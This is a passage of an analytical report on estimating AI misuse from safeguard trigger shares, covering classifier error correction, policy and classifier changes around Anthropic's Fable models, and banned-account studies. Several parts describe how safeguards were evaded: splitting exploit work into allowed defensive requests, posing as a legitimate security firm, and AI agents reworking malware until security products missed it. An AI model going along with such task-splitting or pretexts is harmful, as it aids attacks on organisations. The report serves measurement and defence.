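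| Method | Half-width of the interval with the safety classifier | With the careful language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.51 points | 0.11 points |
| PPI | 0.47 points | 0.10 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.12 points | 0.08 points |

The safety classifier is almost useless for measuring misuse. Ordinary PPI makes the estimate nearly four times less precise than the human labels alone, and PPI++ avoids this loss only by giving the classifier almost no weight. A developer that deliberately blocks a wide safety margin should therefore use a separate model to measure misuse. With the careful model, PPI++ is as precise as using 2.4 times as many human labels alone.

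Real models may not be accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the seven was accurate enough, even with an unlimited number of machine labels, though the strongest came close.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because PPI can give a wrong estimate if the labelled sample has a different share of true cases from the traffic. PPI is therefore unsuitable for estimating a misuse share of 0.2% when the calibration uses a test set that is half attacks. Rogan–Gladen would still work if the classifier's error rates were the same on the test set and the traffic, but the chemistry results suggest that they often are not. If a developer draws its labelled sample at random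 from current traffic, it avoids this problem, and PPI++ is the better choice.

### When the text does not settle the label

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. In cybersecurity, the right label often depends on whether the system's owner gave permission, and labelling more conversations won't help if they don't mention it.

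Splitting a task into pieces causes a related problem. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to get the model to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities and reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic found that in 10 of them, the testers had divided the task into defensive or educational requests that its policy allows. A reviewer who read those requests one at a time would have been right to call each one harmless.

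The available measurements of reviewer agreement come from other subjects. Daepp and Slaughter's two reviewers agreed 69.8% of the time, and the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers agreed 71–77% of the time. At Pinterest, even the majority vote of three people differed measurably from a single person's review. Agreement about authorisation could well be lower, since reviewers would often have to guess.

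Small errors by reviewers matter most among unflagged sessions. If reviewers mislabeled one in a thousand harmless sessions as misuse, they would report about 10 false cases in the 10,000 unflagged sessions. That would raise the estimated share by almost 0.1 percentage points when the true share is 0.2%. Pinterest has experts recheck the detections that most influence an unusual result, which would be sensible here too. But Dobi and colleagues warn that when unclear policy is the main problem, more labels alone won't make the result more convincing.

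A developer can deal with this honestly by adding a third label, "cannot tell", and publishing a range. Suppose the reviewers of the 1,000 flagged sessions can be sure about only 20 of the 60 cases of misuse, because the other 40 look the same as 120 legitimate security tests.

| Label | Flagged sessions in the sample | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly misuse | 20 | 0.06% |
| Cannot tell | 160 | 0.51% |
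| Clearly harmless | 820 | 2.61% |

Counting only the clear cases gives the lowest estimate, 0.06%, and adding all the unclear ones gives the highest, 0.57%. Allowing for sampling error and applying the rule of three to unflagged sessions (assuming that reviewers found no unclear cases there) widens the range to 0.04% to 0.68%. If reviewers labelled every session, the sampling error would disappear, but the range from 0.06% to 0.57% would remain.

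Information from outside the conversation can narrow the range. If 100 of the 160 unclear sessions came from accounts the developer had verified as belonging to penetration testers, and it counted these sessions as legitimate, the highest estimate would fall to 0.25%. The developer could also ask customers whether they had authorised a test, though criminals would presumably lie and say they had.

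A report could also publish separate estimates for different kinds of reviewers. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method for tasks where groups of people disagree. It combines machine and human labels to estimate each group's average answer with its own interval, and it collects more human labels from the groups whose answers the model predicts worst. In cybersecurity, this could produce one misuse share based on penetration testers' judgments and another based on fraud investigators' judgments. Averaging the two would hide how much the result depends on who did the labelling.

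## Comparing shares across products and over time

A trigger share that a developer publishes every month can change for at least five reasons. People may ask for different things, the mix of users may change, or the developer may change the model, the policy or the classifier. Only the first of these reflects a change in demand. In Anthropic's Fable series, the user mix, model, policy and classifier all changed within five months of the launch, sometimes several on the same day.

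| What changed | Example | Likely effect on the trigger share |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of users | After 7 July, subscribers on most plans needed usage credits for Fable 5 | Unclear; occasional users may have left |
| Model | Fable 5.1 succeeded Fable 5 in September | Unclear; classifiers also check answers, and a new model writes different ones |
| Policy | Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities | Down |
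| Classifier | The cyber classifier of 1 July flags routine coding more often | Up |

Tests of Fable 5 show how much the trigger share depends on the mix of requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on *Agents' Last Exam*, a test for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, since (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) is about 0.15. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the questions. If a service's users moved from everyday questions towards graduate-level science, its trigger share would rise even if none of them intended harm.

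### The break in June

The suspension of 12 June splits the Fable series in two, with the launch figure before it and the stricter cyber classifier of 1 July after it.

The traffic also differed. Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's apps and API, while customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait, Anthropic said at the time. For the first week, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly limit on the model, and after that they paid with usage credits. A share from the first week of July would therefore cover different people from a share later that month.

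Anthropic had also made its hidden safeguard on frontier model development an ordinary visible one, so a count of all fallbacks in July would include a category that the launch figure probably left out.

Outsiders can easily mistake a stricter classifier for a weaker model. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that users in July were sure Fable had become "dumber". An outside benchmarking firm took a day to show that the model's weights had not changed and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

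### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic updated only the biology safeguards, which makes this the most informative change in the series. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It then generated new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

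In testing, Anthropic found that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. According to a footnote, total fallbacks fell by roughly 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (an agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the API platform.

We can use these numbers to estimate what share of the earlier fallbacks concerned biology. If that share was *b* on a product, and only biology fallbacks fell, the total fell by a fraction 0.85 × *b*. Dividing the fractional fall in the total by 0.85 gives *b*.

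| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's implied part before the update | Biology's implied part afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

Before August, most fallbacks on Claude.ai were therefore about biology, while most on the API platform were not. The launch figure combined all the categories, so it could have reflected mostly health questions in one product and mostly security work in another. The guess that biology made up a good part of the total was right for Claude.ai but wrong for programmers' tools.

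The calculation assumes the 85% drop in biology fallbacks holds on each product, which may not be true. People on Claude.ai probably ask more of the everyday health questions that the update unblocked, while API customers may do more of the professional research that Anthropic still blocks. If biology fallbacks on the API platform fell by only 40%, biology's share of fallbacks there was 17.5% instead of 8%. The range is narrower on Claude.ai, where biology must have made up at least 67% of fallbacks, because the update can't have removed more biology fallbacks than there were.

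Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it reported the figure as the fall in biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September launch post, says the safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If the September wording is accurate, biology fallbacks as a whole probably fell by less than 85%, since research questions still trigger the classifier. Biology's implied part would then be larger on every product.

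### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the model, the cyber policy and the cyber classifier together. The roughly 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions that Axios reported for "some users" is an average for Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's launch post also says that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. This is a different measure, because interventions also include correct blocks. Both figures can be true if almost every intervention was a false positive, or if correct blocks fell by about the same percentage.

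Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. That is a policy change, and it is little evidence of the classifier's accuracy. Suppose Fable 5's cyber safeguards intervened 100 times: 50 in ordinary coding, 30 in searches of source code for vulnerabilities, and 20 in requests for exploits. If the new classifier makes 30 fewer mistakes in ordinary coding and the new policy permits all 30 searches, interventions fall by 60%, to 40. Only half of that drop comes from better classification.

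Price may also have changed the mix of use. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost up to about 45% less than Fable 5 for work that relies heavily on agents. If customers respond by running agents for longer, the number of interventions per session can rise again even though the classifier is the same.

The September release contains one clean comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so apart from random variation between runs, a difference between their scores should come from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each diverted task can lower the score by at most one task's worth, so the 5.1-point gap suggests that the safeguards diverted at least 5% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. The fraction is probably higher, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of the diverted tasks anyway. According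 to paddo, these were tasks "with no cyber in them".

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

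If these were the only two categories, the three percentages are enough to work out how Fable 5.1's blocks divided between them. Let *c* be the part that concerned cybersecurity:

0.60*c* + 0.40(1 − *c*) = 0.55

The solution is *c* = 0.75, so about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks on these products concerned cybersecurity and a quarter biology. This estimate depends on how Anthropic rounded its figures. If it rounded each to the nearest whole per cent, *c* is between 0.7 and 0.8. If it rounded to the nearest five per cent, *c* is between 0.5 and 1.

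If 5% of the blocks concerned something else, such as distillation, and their number didn't change, cybersecurity made up 85% and biology only 10%. The test doesn't cover the API, where biology fallbacks were rarest in August, so including it would probably raise cybersecurity's share further.

The two cyber reductions of 60% cannot be combined into a single fall of 84%, although two successive falls of 60% would leave 16% of the original number. The September figure is an average per session in Claude Code, while the November figure covers blocks in three products during early testing. Early testers may also use the model differently from the public. Even a valid combined figure would not show how common interventions were before or after the fall. An 84% fall could take Claude Code from 10 interventions per 100 sessions to 1.6, or from 1 to 0.16.

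None of these reductions means that fewer people wanted help with attacks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If that is correct, most of the blocks that disappeared were unnecessary. The mix of users may soon change again, because Anthropic also announced a 20% price cut in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

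### The Codex fault of February 2026

A share can also jump because something breaks. In February 2026, a fault in OpenAI's cybersecurity checks wrongly flagged some Codex users for cyber abuse. OpenAI later appeared to have fixed the fault, and most of these users regained access to GPT-5.3-Codex without having to do anything.

The switch was hard to notice at the time because OpenAI had added a rerouting notice to a test version of Codex's command-line tool but not yet to the other versions. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user described working normally from the morning until the tool suddenly became much slower. The user turned on detailed logging and found, in an entry dated 12 February, that GPT-5.2 was answering. A later commenter in the thread reported that the rerouting had come back even though they had verified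 their identity with OpenAI. It is unclear from the logs whether the fault or an ordinary check caused this switch.

On its help page, OpenAI warns that the checks may occasionally flag legitimate activity, but does not give the number of users affected by the February fault. Such a fault could have a large effect on a published share. Suppose a check normally flags 0.5% of users each day, and a fault raises this to 10% for one day. The average daily share for a 30-day month rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%. If the developer instead counts everyone it flagged at least once that month, and the same people use the tool every day, the share is at least 10%. Without a note about the fault, readers could mistake either figure for a surge in attempted hacking.

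### Running the old and new classifiers together

A developer can separate these causes by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of traffic and publishing both results. Because the users and requests are the same, any difference comes from the classifiers or the policy they enforce. Statistical agencies similarly run the old and new versions of a survey side by side for a while when they redesign it.

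The following example uses invented samples from June and September. The developer replaced its classifier in between.

| Share of sessions flagged | June sample | September sample |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| New classifier | 2.0% | 1.6% |

If the developer published only its live figures, readers would see 4.0% in June and 1.6% in September, a fall of 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. But the old classifier would have flagged 3.2% of sessions in September. The new classifier therefore accounts for 1.6 points of the fall, and changes in traffic account for the other 0.8.

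Only part of that 0.8-point fall reflects a change in demand. Suppose coding made up 20% of sessions in June, and the old classifier flagged 12% of coding sessions and 2% of the rest. By September, coding is down to 15% of sessions, and the old classifier flags 10% of coding sessions and still 2% of the rest. With September's mix and June's flag rates, the share would have been 3.5%. The shift away from coding therefore explains 0.5 points of the fall, and a change in what programmers ask for explains the other 0.3 points, which is an eighth of the fall in the published figures.

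The split between the classifier effect and the traffic effect depends on which is calculated first. If the classifier effect is measured first, on the June sample, it is 2.0 points and the traffic effect is 0.4. Ratios don't depend on the order in this example, because the new classifier halves the share in both months and the change in traffic lowers it by a fifth under both classifiers. If a developer publishes all four percentages, readers can do the calculation either way.

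Using one sample for both classifiers also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the September sample has 10,000 sessions. The old classifier flags 320 of them, and the new one flags 160 of those 320 and no others. The difference is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.25 points. If each classifier had its own sample of 10,000 sessions, the interval would be plus or minus 0.42 points, because the two samples would also differ by chance.

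The developer should also publish how many sessions only the old classifier flagged and how many only the new one flagged. If the new classifier flagged 100 of the original 320 sessions and 60 others, its total would still be 160, but some users would have lost help they used to get.

To run the old system on conversations with a new model, Anthropic would have to feed the text through the old model, because the cyber probe reads that model's activations. This takes computation, though much less than generating new answers.

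Blocks also complicate comparisons because they change the rest of the conversation. Once Opus takes over, the user sees different answers and may ask different questions. This matters little when a developer runs a stricter classifier on conversations that took place under a looser one, provided the stricter one flags everything the looser one does. The conversation would have been the same up to the first flag, and calculating a share of sessions requires only that flag. When a developer instead runs a looser classifier on conversations that took place under a stricter one, earlier blocks have already altered some of those conversations.

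The developer can avoid storing old conversations by running the second classifier in the background on live traffic and keeping only its verdicts. Anthropic did this with its newer weapons classifiers. It also tested several models' safeguards on the same defensive sessions, which is even closer to a parallel run. But that test didn't include Fable's own traffic, so it can't make Fable's shares from June, July and September comparable. To do that, Anthropic would need a random sample of all Fable traffic around each change.

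### Why the shares can't rank companies

Comparing two companies adds more differences, and the companies have no shared sample that could remove them. Suppose two companies have identical users, who send each company a million requests in 50,000 sessions. The first company has a wide safety margin, flags 2,000 of its sessions and reports a share of 4%. The second has a narrow margin, flags 500 of its requests and reports a share of 0.05%.

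The first company's figure is 80 times higher, even though demand for dangerous help is the same at both companies. If the second company's flags fell in 250 sessions, its session share would be 0.5%, so the choice of unit accounts for a factor of 10 and the safety margin for the remaining factor of 8.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their shares in different units and adjust their safeguards on separate schedules. OpenAI warned of stricter checks in the same week that Anthropic relaxed its own, as Kelly points out in *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post from Waxell, which sells monitoring software for AI agents.

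OpenAI's warning concerned Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to Kelly, the company expected the safeguards "to create more friction than we ultimately intend". The safeguards can pause or stop a task because of suspected cyber misuse by the user or unauthorised behaviour by the agent. A count of these interruptions would therefore include events unrelated to what the user wanted, and Anthropic's trigger share doesn't appear to include such events.

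A ranking could also reward a careless developer and penalize a cautious one. A developer with a more capable model has good reason to block more borderline requests, which raises its trigger share, while a careless developer could get the lowest share in the industry by switching its classifiers off. Running both companies' classifiers on one agreed set of conversations would show which safeguards are stricter. Readers could then begin to estimate how much of the gap between the published shares comes from differences between the companies' users.

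## What a share reveals about demand for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer published a trigger share with a clear unit and measured error rates, and kept the same classifier for a year. Many readers would use the figure to judge demand, taking a low share to mean that few people want dangerous help and a high share to mean that the service is full of attackers.

Demand is what people would ask for if nothing stopped them. A trigger share covers only the requests they made to one service, often knowing what that service blocks.

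### From few flags to few attackers

A low share is fairly good evidence of low demand. If a classifier catches most misuse, its trigger share puts a ceiling on the misuse share. The argument is stronger for Fable 5, because its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions even with a wide safety margin. Attackers who asked openly for help must have been a small part of Fable's users.

A small share of a large service's users can be a lot of people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.01% of them would be 120,000 people. If a classifier flagged that many users in a week and only one in a hundred was a real attacker, that would be 1,200 attackers.

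Skilled attackers also disguise their requests so that classifiers miss them.

### How one operator disappears in a percentage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

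At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. At a constant three requests per second, it would have made about 260,000 a day, or 0.026% of traffic on a hypothetical service that handles a billion requests a day. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day. At 3,000 per second, the operation would have made up about a quarter of that service's traffic, and anyone watching the total would have noticed it.

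The operation's effect on a trigger share was probably even smaller than 0.026%, a figure that holds only if the classifier flags every request. The attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. A classifier that judged each task separately might have flagged very few of them.

Percentages also don't measure how long attackers persist or how much damage they do. A teenager who asks for malware once and gives up counts as one flagged user, and so does a professional who works for months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and kept modifying the malware until the products no longer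 detected it. In another case, a criminal broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

### From many flags to great danger

A high share can also be evidence of high danger. If the fraction of flags that are correct stays the same, twice as many flags means twice as many attacks. A sudden jump in a narrow category such as ransomware would be a good reason to investigate if the classifier hasn't changed. Even harmless flags can be dangerous if there are so many that reviewers miss a real attack while clearing them.

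The main problem is that most flagged cybersecurity work is probably routine defence. For example, OpenAI's Codex Security searches customers' code for flaws and proposes repairs. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities by April 2026. If more companies start checking their software this way, flags may increase while the companies become harder to attack.

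Security professionals complain that blocks fall mainly on defenders. Defenders probably far outnumber attackers and have little reason to disguise what they are doing, so they get blocked when they honestly describe a penetration test. Attackers can rephrase a request or lie about its purpose. OpenAI accepts part of this complaint in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), acknowledging that such restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

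Developers reply that defenders can prove who they are. OpenAI's trusted-access programme uses identity checks and other criteria that the company describes as clear and objective. OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic directs professionals with higher-risk work to its Cyber Verification Program.

This is a reasonable answer for a security company with a compliance department, but it helps less if the defender's obligations conflict with the programme's conditions. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may come with limits for customers who don't let it keep their data or who use the models through another company's platform. A legitimate consultant whose clients forbid data retention might still not get full access.

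As verified users drop out of the count, attackers make up a larger share of the accounts that remain. Suppose a classifier flags 95 defenders and 5 attackers. If 80 of the defenders pass verification and stop being flagged, the number of flagged accounts falls from 100 to 20, but the attackers' share rises from 5% to 25%.

### People who stop asking or go elsewhere

A block can change what people ask for. Someone who learns that Fable won't write exploits may stop asking it to. The trigger share then falls, although the person still wants the exploit.

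Suppose 100 attackers use a new model and its classifier flags 80 of them. Attackers learn that the safeguards are strict. Ten give up, 30 switch to an older model from the same developer, 40 download an open-weight model (one that anyone can run on their own computers), and 20 keep trying. If the classifier still catches 80% of those who remain, it flags 16. The number of flagged attackers has fallen by 80%, but only 10% of the original attackers have stopped.

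Open-weight models are a realistic alternative to closed ones for attackers. The security company F5 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026. The estimate uses an index of general capabilities, so the gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer has no record of what they do with it, so no usage share counts attackers who use these models this way.

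It is unclear how many attackers have moved. Developers see misuse only of their own models, as Anthropic said when it disclosed the espionage campaign.

Blocks can also temporarily raise a trigger share. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards. One person who tries fifty versions of a forbidden request could add fifty flagged sessions, even though demand has grown by one person at most.

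### What banned accounts show

The most detailed public evidence on actual cyber misuse comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a summary of each user's activity, then matched it to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

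Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm they requested, and how much damage they did or could have done. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, keeping only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. The sample therefore leaves out attackers who escaped detection, and probably many whom Anthropic banned quickly after a few crude requests. It may also favour users of coding agents, which tend to leave long records of their actions. This could be one reason why 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

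One possible explanation for the rise from 33% to 56% is that attackers became more dangerous, which is the study's main conclusion. The techniques they used give this some support, since searches for accounts inside compromised networks rose by 8.9% while phishing fell by 8.6%. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. If investigators get better at spotting serious operations, more of these enter the sample, which also changes the techniques found in it.

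The two percentages also can't establish the study's claim that the number of attackers grew. If 532 of the accounts belonged to the first half and 300 to the second, the number at medium risk or higher would have fallen from about 178 to 168, even though their share of the sample rose. Next year's figures may be even harder to compare, because Anthropic has since expanded its detection of the techniques most common among high-risk users.

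The September threat report covers a different and smaller selection of cases. Anthropic says they are the most notable and novel activity it had found and "aren't typical misuse." The attackers in the cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The only case involving Fable or Mythos was illicit distillation.

Anthropic says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and those safeguards may well have kept attackers away. Time is also a factor, because the report covers nine months but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 65 days of them, and investigators need time to uncover an operation. Attackers may also have stayed with Opus because it was good enough and had fewer restrictions. In that case, the absence of attacks using Fable would show that demand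 was being met by another Anthropic model.

It is also unclear how Anthropic classified failed attempts. In its apps, a blocked request on Fable passes to an Opus model, so an attacker who tried Fable first could appear in the investigators' records as an Opus user. If the statement covers blocked attempts, nearly all of Fable's cyber triggers during those weeks came from legitimate users or people Anthropic had not identified as attackers.

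### Indicators that may say more

Developers could publish other figures alongside a trigger share. The next table shows how two invented events would affect five indicators on a service with a million sessions a week, 3% of which trigger a classifier. In the first event, 5,000 students each run one practice session for a hacking course. In the second, a spy group runs 200 sessions against thirty organisations. The classifier flags all of these sessions, and the developer later identifies the spies.

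| Indicator | Students take a hacking course | A spy group attacks thirty organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger share | Rises from 3.0% to 3.5% | Rises from 3.00% to 3.02% |
| Confirmed malicious actors | No change | One more |
| Sum of risk scores | No change | Up to 100 more |
| Trusted-access applications | May rise by thousands | No change, or one under a false name |
| Adults who report a cyber incident in a poll | No change | Probably too few to notice |

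The trigger share reacts far more to the students than to the spies.

Unlike a share of usage, a count of confirmed malicious actors doesn't change when one person makes the same request fifty times or when millions of casual users join the service. But developers usually count accounts, and one actor can have several. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned several accounts over ten days as it identified them, all linked to one group. One account can also carry requests from more than one actor. The September report describes criminals who used a victim's stolen AI API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, so their requests would have appeared under the victim's name.

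The number of actors found also depends on how hard the developer looks. A developer that doubles its team of investigators may report more actors than a competitor that has hardly looked.

Weighting each actor by severity should make serious operations count for more, but how much more depends on the weights. In the study of banned accounts, the espionage group received the maximum score of 100, and the average was 46.8. If the scores were added up, the group would count about as much as two average accounts, which seems far too little for an attempt to break into thirty organisations.

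Counting an attacker's techniques wouldn't solve this. Guru and colleagues found that the group used 30 techniques, but that dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many and several low-risk users used more. The group was so dangerous because it had built a system in which Claude could carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help.

The risk score also measures how concerning a case is, not how much harm it caused. Because the score adds three parts together, an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a working exploit can get a substantial score without any criminal intent. Instead of choosing a single set of weights, a developer could publish the number of actors at each risk level. Readers could then apply their own weights, such as giving one critical case more weight than a thousand low-risk ones.

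Applications to trusted-access programmes show how many people want restricted capabilities enough to identify themselves, and they are the best available sign of legitimate demand. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These round numbers describe the programme's size but don't show how many people applied or how many OpenAI turned down.

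Even with exact figures, an approval rate would be ambiguous. OpenAI might reject an applicant because of missing documents. The number of approvals can rise only because the company automates its checks. Some applicants may not want any special capability, but fewer false positives.

Approval doesn't prove good intentions. According to Anthropic, an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. The attacker could have presented a convincing record as a security researcher. A developer should therefore also publish how many approved users it later banned. This figure would have a clear denominator, the number of approved users, but it would cover only the misuse that the developer detected.

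Applications could also help interpret the trigger share. Suppose a developer flagged 1,000 accounts in January, and 300 of their owners had passed verification by June. If the vetting was sound, at least 30% of the flagged accounts belonged to legitimate professionals. The true figure would probably be higher, since many professionals never apply.

Counts of actual attacks include those that used open-weight models or no AI at all, so displacement to other tools doesn't distort them. They measure harm more directly than any count of requests, but they can't show which model an attacker used or whether AI made a difference.

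Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. The share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase between the two polls. This is useful evidence against a large, sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people after Fable 5 launched.

A poll can easily miss a smaller rise. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a separate survey with Ipsos in October, covered 2,015 adults and used 90% confidence intervals. If the two cyber polls were about that size and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, the margin of error on the change would be about 1.6 percentage points. A rise from 10% to 11% would fall within that margin but would mean roughly 2.7 million more victims. Fable 5 was also offline for almost three weeks between June and September. People may not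 discover for months that someone has stolen their data, and many attacks target organisations, whose employees may never hear of them.

Figures from organisations look worse. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter so far (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). In a Reuters survey, 16 security firms reported that breaches had increased by 30% to 100%. The firms blamed AI, and some said they were turning clients away (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

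These figures have their own weaknesses. Security firms see only the victims who call them, and they have a commercial interest in people worrying about attacks. The regulator knows only about incidents that organisations discover and report. Its total for all data incidents, which includes emails sent to the wrong person, also reached a record 4,604, so organisations may have been reporting more. Most of the cyber incidents fell into a catch-all category, and Martin notes that their nature is unknown. Reports of ransomware fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026, though the regulator may not count extortion that involves only stolen data.

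The British and American figures can both be right, because one describes organisations and the other individuals. Attacks on companies could have risen sharply without enough adults noticing to change a poll's results.

A count of attacks that involve AI can rise even when the total number of attacks stays the same, because existing criminals may adopt AI for work they already did. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites one such count, a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. CSIS argues that the urgent problem is AI making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible. A classifier would classify some of that help, such as translating a message or tidying up a script, as harmless, so a trigger share would not include it.

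The number of newly disclosed software vulnerabilities is even harder to interpret. Epoch AI attributes part of a surge in serious vulnerabilities in 2026 to easier discovery, and suggests that more people may also have been looking. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing alone, its programme for helping selected organisations secure their software, has found over 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Defenders add to the count when they report flaws for vendors to fix, so a rise may mean that software is becoming safer.

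## Estimating the share without the developer's logs

Outsiders can't read a developer's records, but users can share their own conversations. Researchers can collect those conversations, count the notices that appear when a safeguard triggers, or send their own test requests.

### Donated conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their paper has the same main title as OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, but different authors. They recruited active ChatGPT users through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Each participant exported their full chat history, and a script on their own device removed names and contact details before the upload.

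GPT-5-mini then sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topic categories, using OpenAI's published definitions and prompt. To limit costs, it read only the first five exchanges of each conversation, so it would miss a security question that came up later.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say the result is close to OpenAI's global breakdown, with slightly more information seeking and writing and slightly less technical help. They quote 28.8% for practical guidance, 22.0% for seeking information, 21.5% for writing and 8.5% for technical help, but their wording does not make clear whether these are the donors' shares or OpenAI's.

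The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers checked two of their other classifiers against human labels, but they checked the topic classifier only by comparing its results with OpenAI's shares. That one comparison can't confirm both the classifier and OpenAI's figures. The researchers also used OpenAI's model and prompt, so they may have reproduced some of OpenAI's errors.

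Where the researchers had human labels, checking the classifier against them changed the estimate substantially. One classifier put roughly a fifth of recent conversations in a class called "Expressing", in which users share emotions or reflections, but its precision was only 35% and its sensitivity 78%. Multiplying the 20% by 0.35/0.78 gives a rough corrected share of about 9%. A cybersecurity share estimated from donated chats would need the same check.

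None of the study's 24 categories is cybersecurity, so it gives no share for it. But the researchers are releasing a label for every conversation and plan to give academics controlled access to some of the text. Those academics could search that text for security work, which isn't possible with a developer's summary statistics.

Recruitment rules also affect the result. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam and colleagues, 2026) collected histories from 300 users through Europeans' legal right to obtain their personal data. It required each user to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The median Clickworker donor had 60 conversations, so more than half of those donors would have been ineligible.

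### Who doesn't donate

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 users of the companion app Character.AI who donated their chat logs with survey participants who didn't. Although people with something to hide have an obvious reason not to donate, those who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were more likely to do so, perhaps because they are also more open with researchers. Donors could also redact sensitive passages first.

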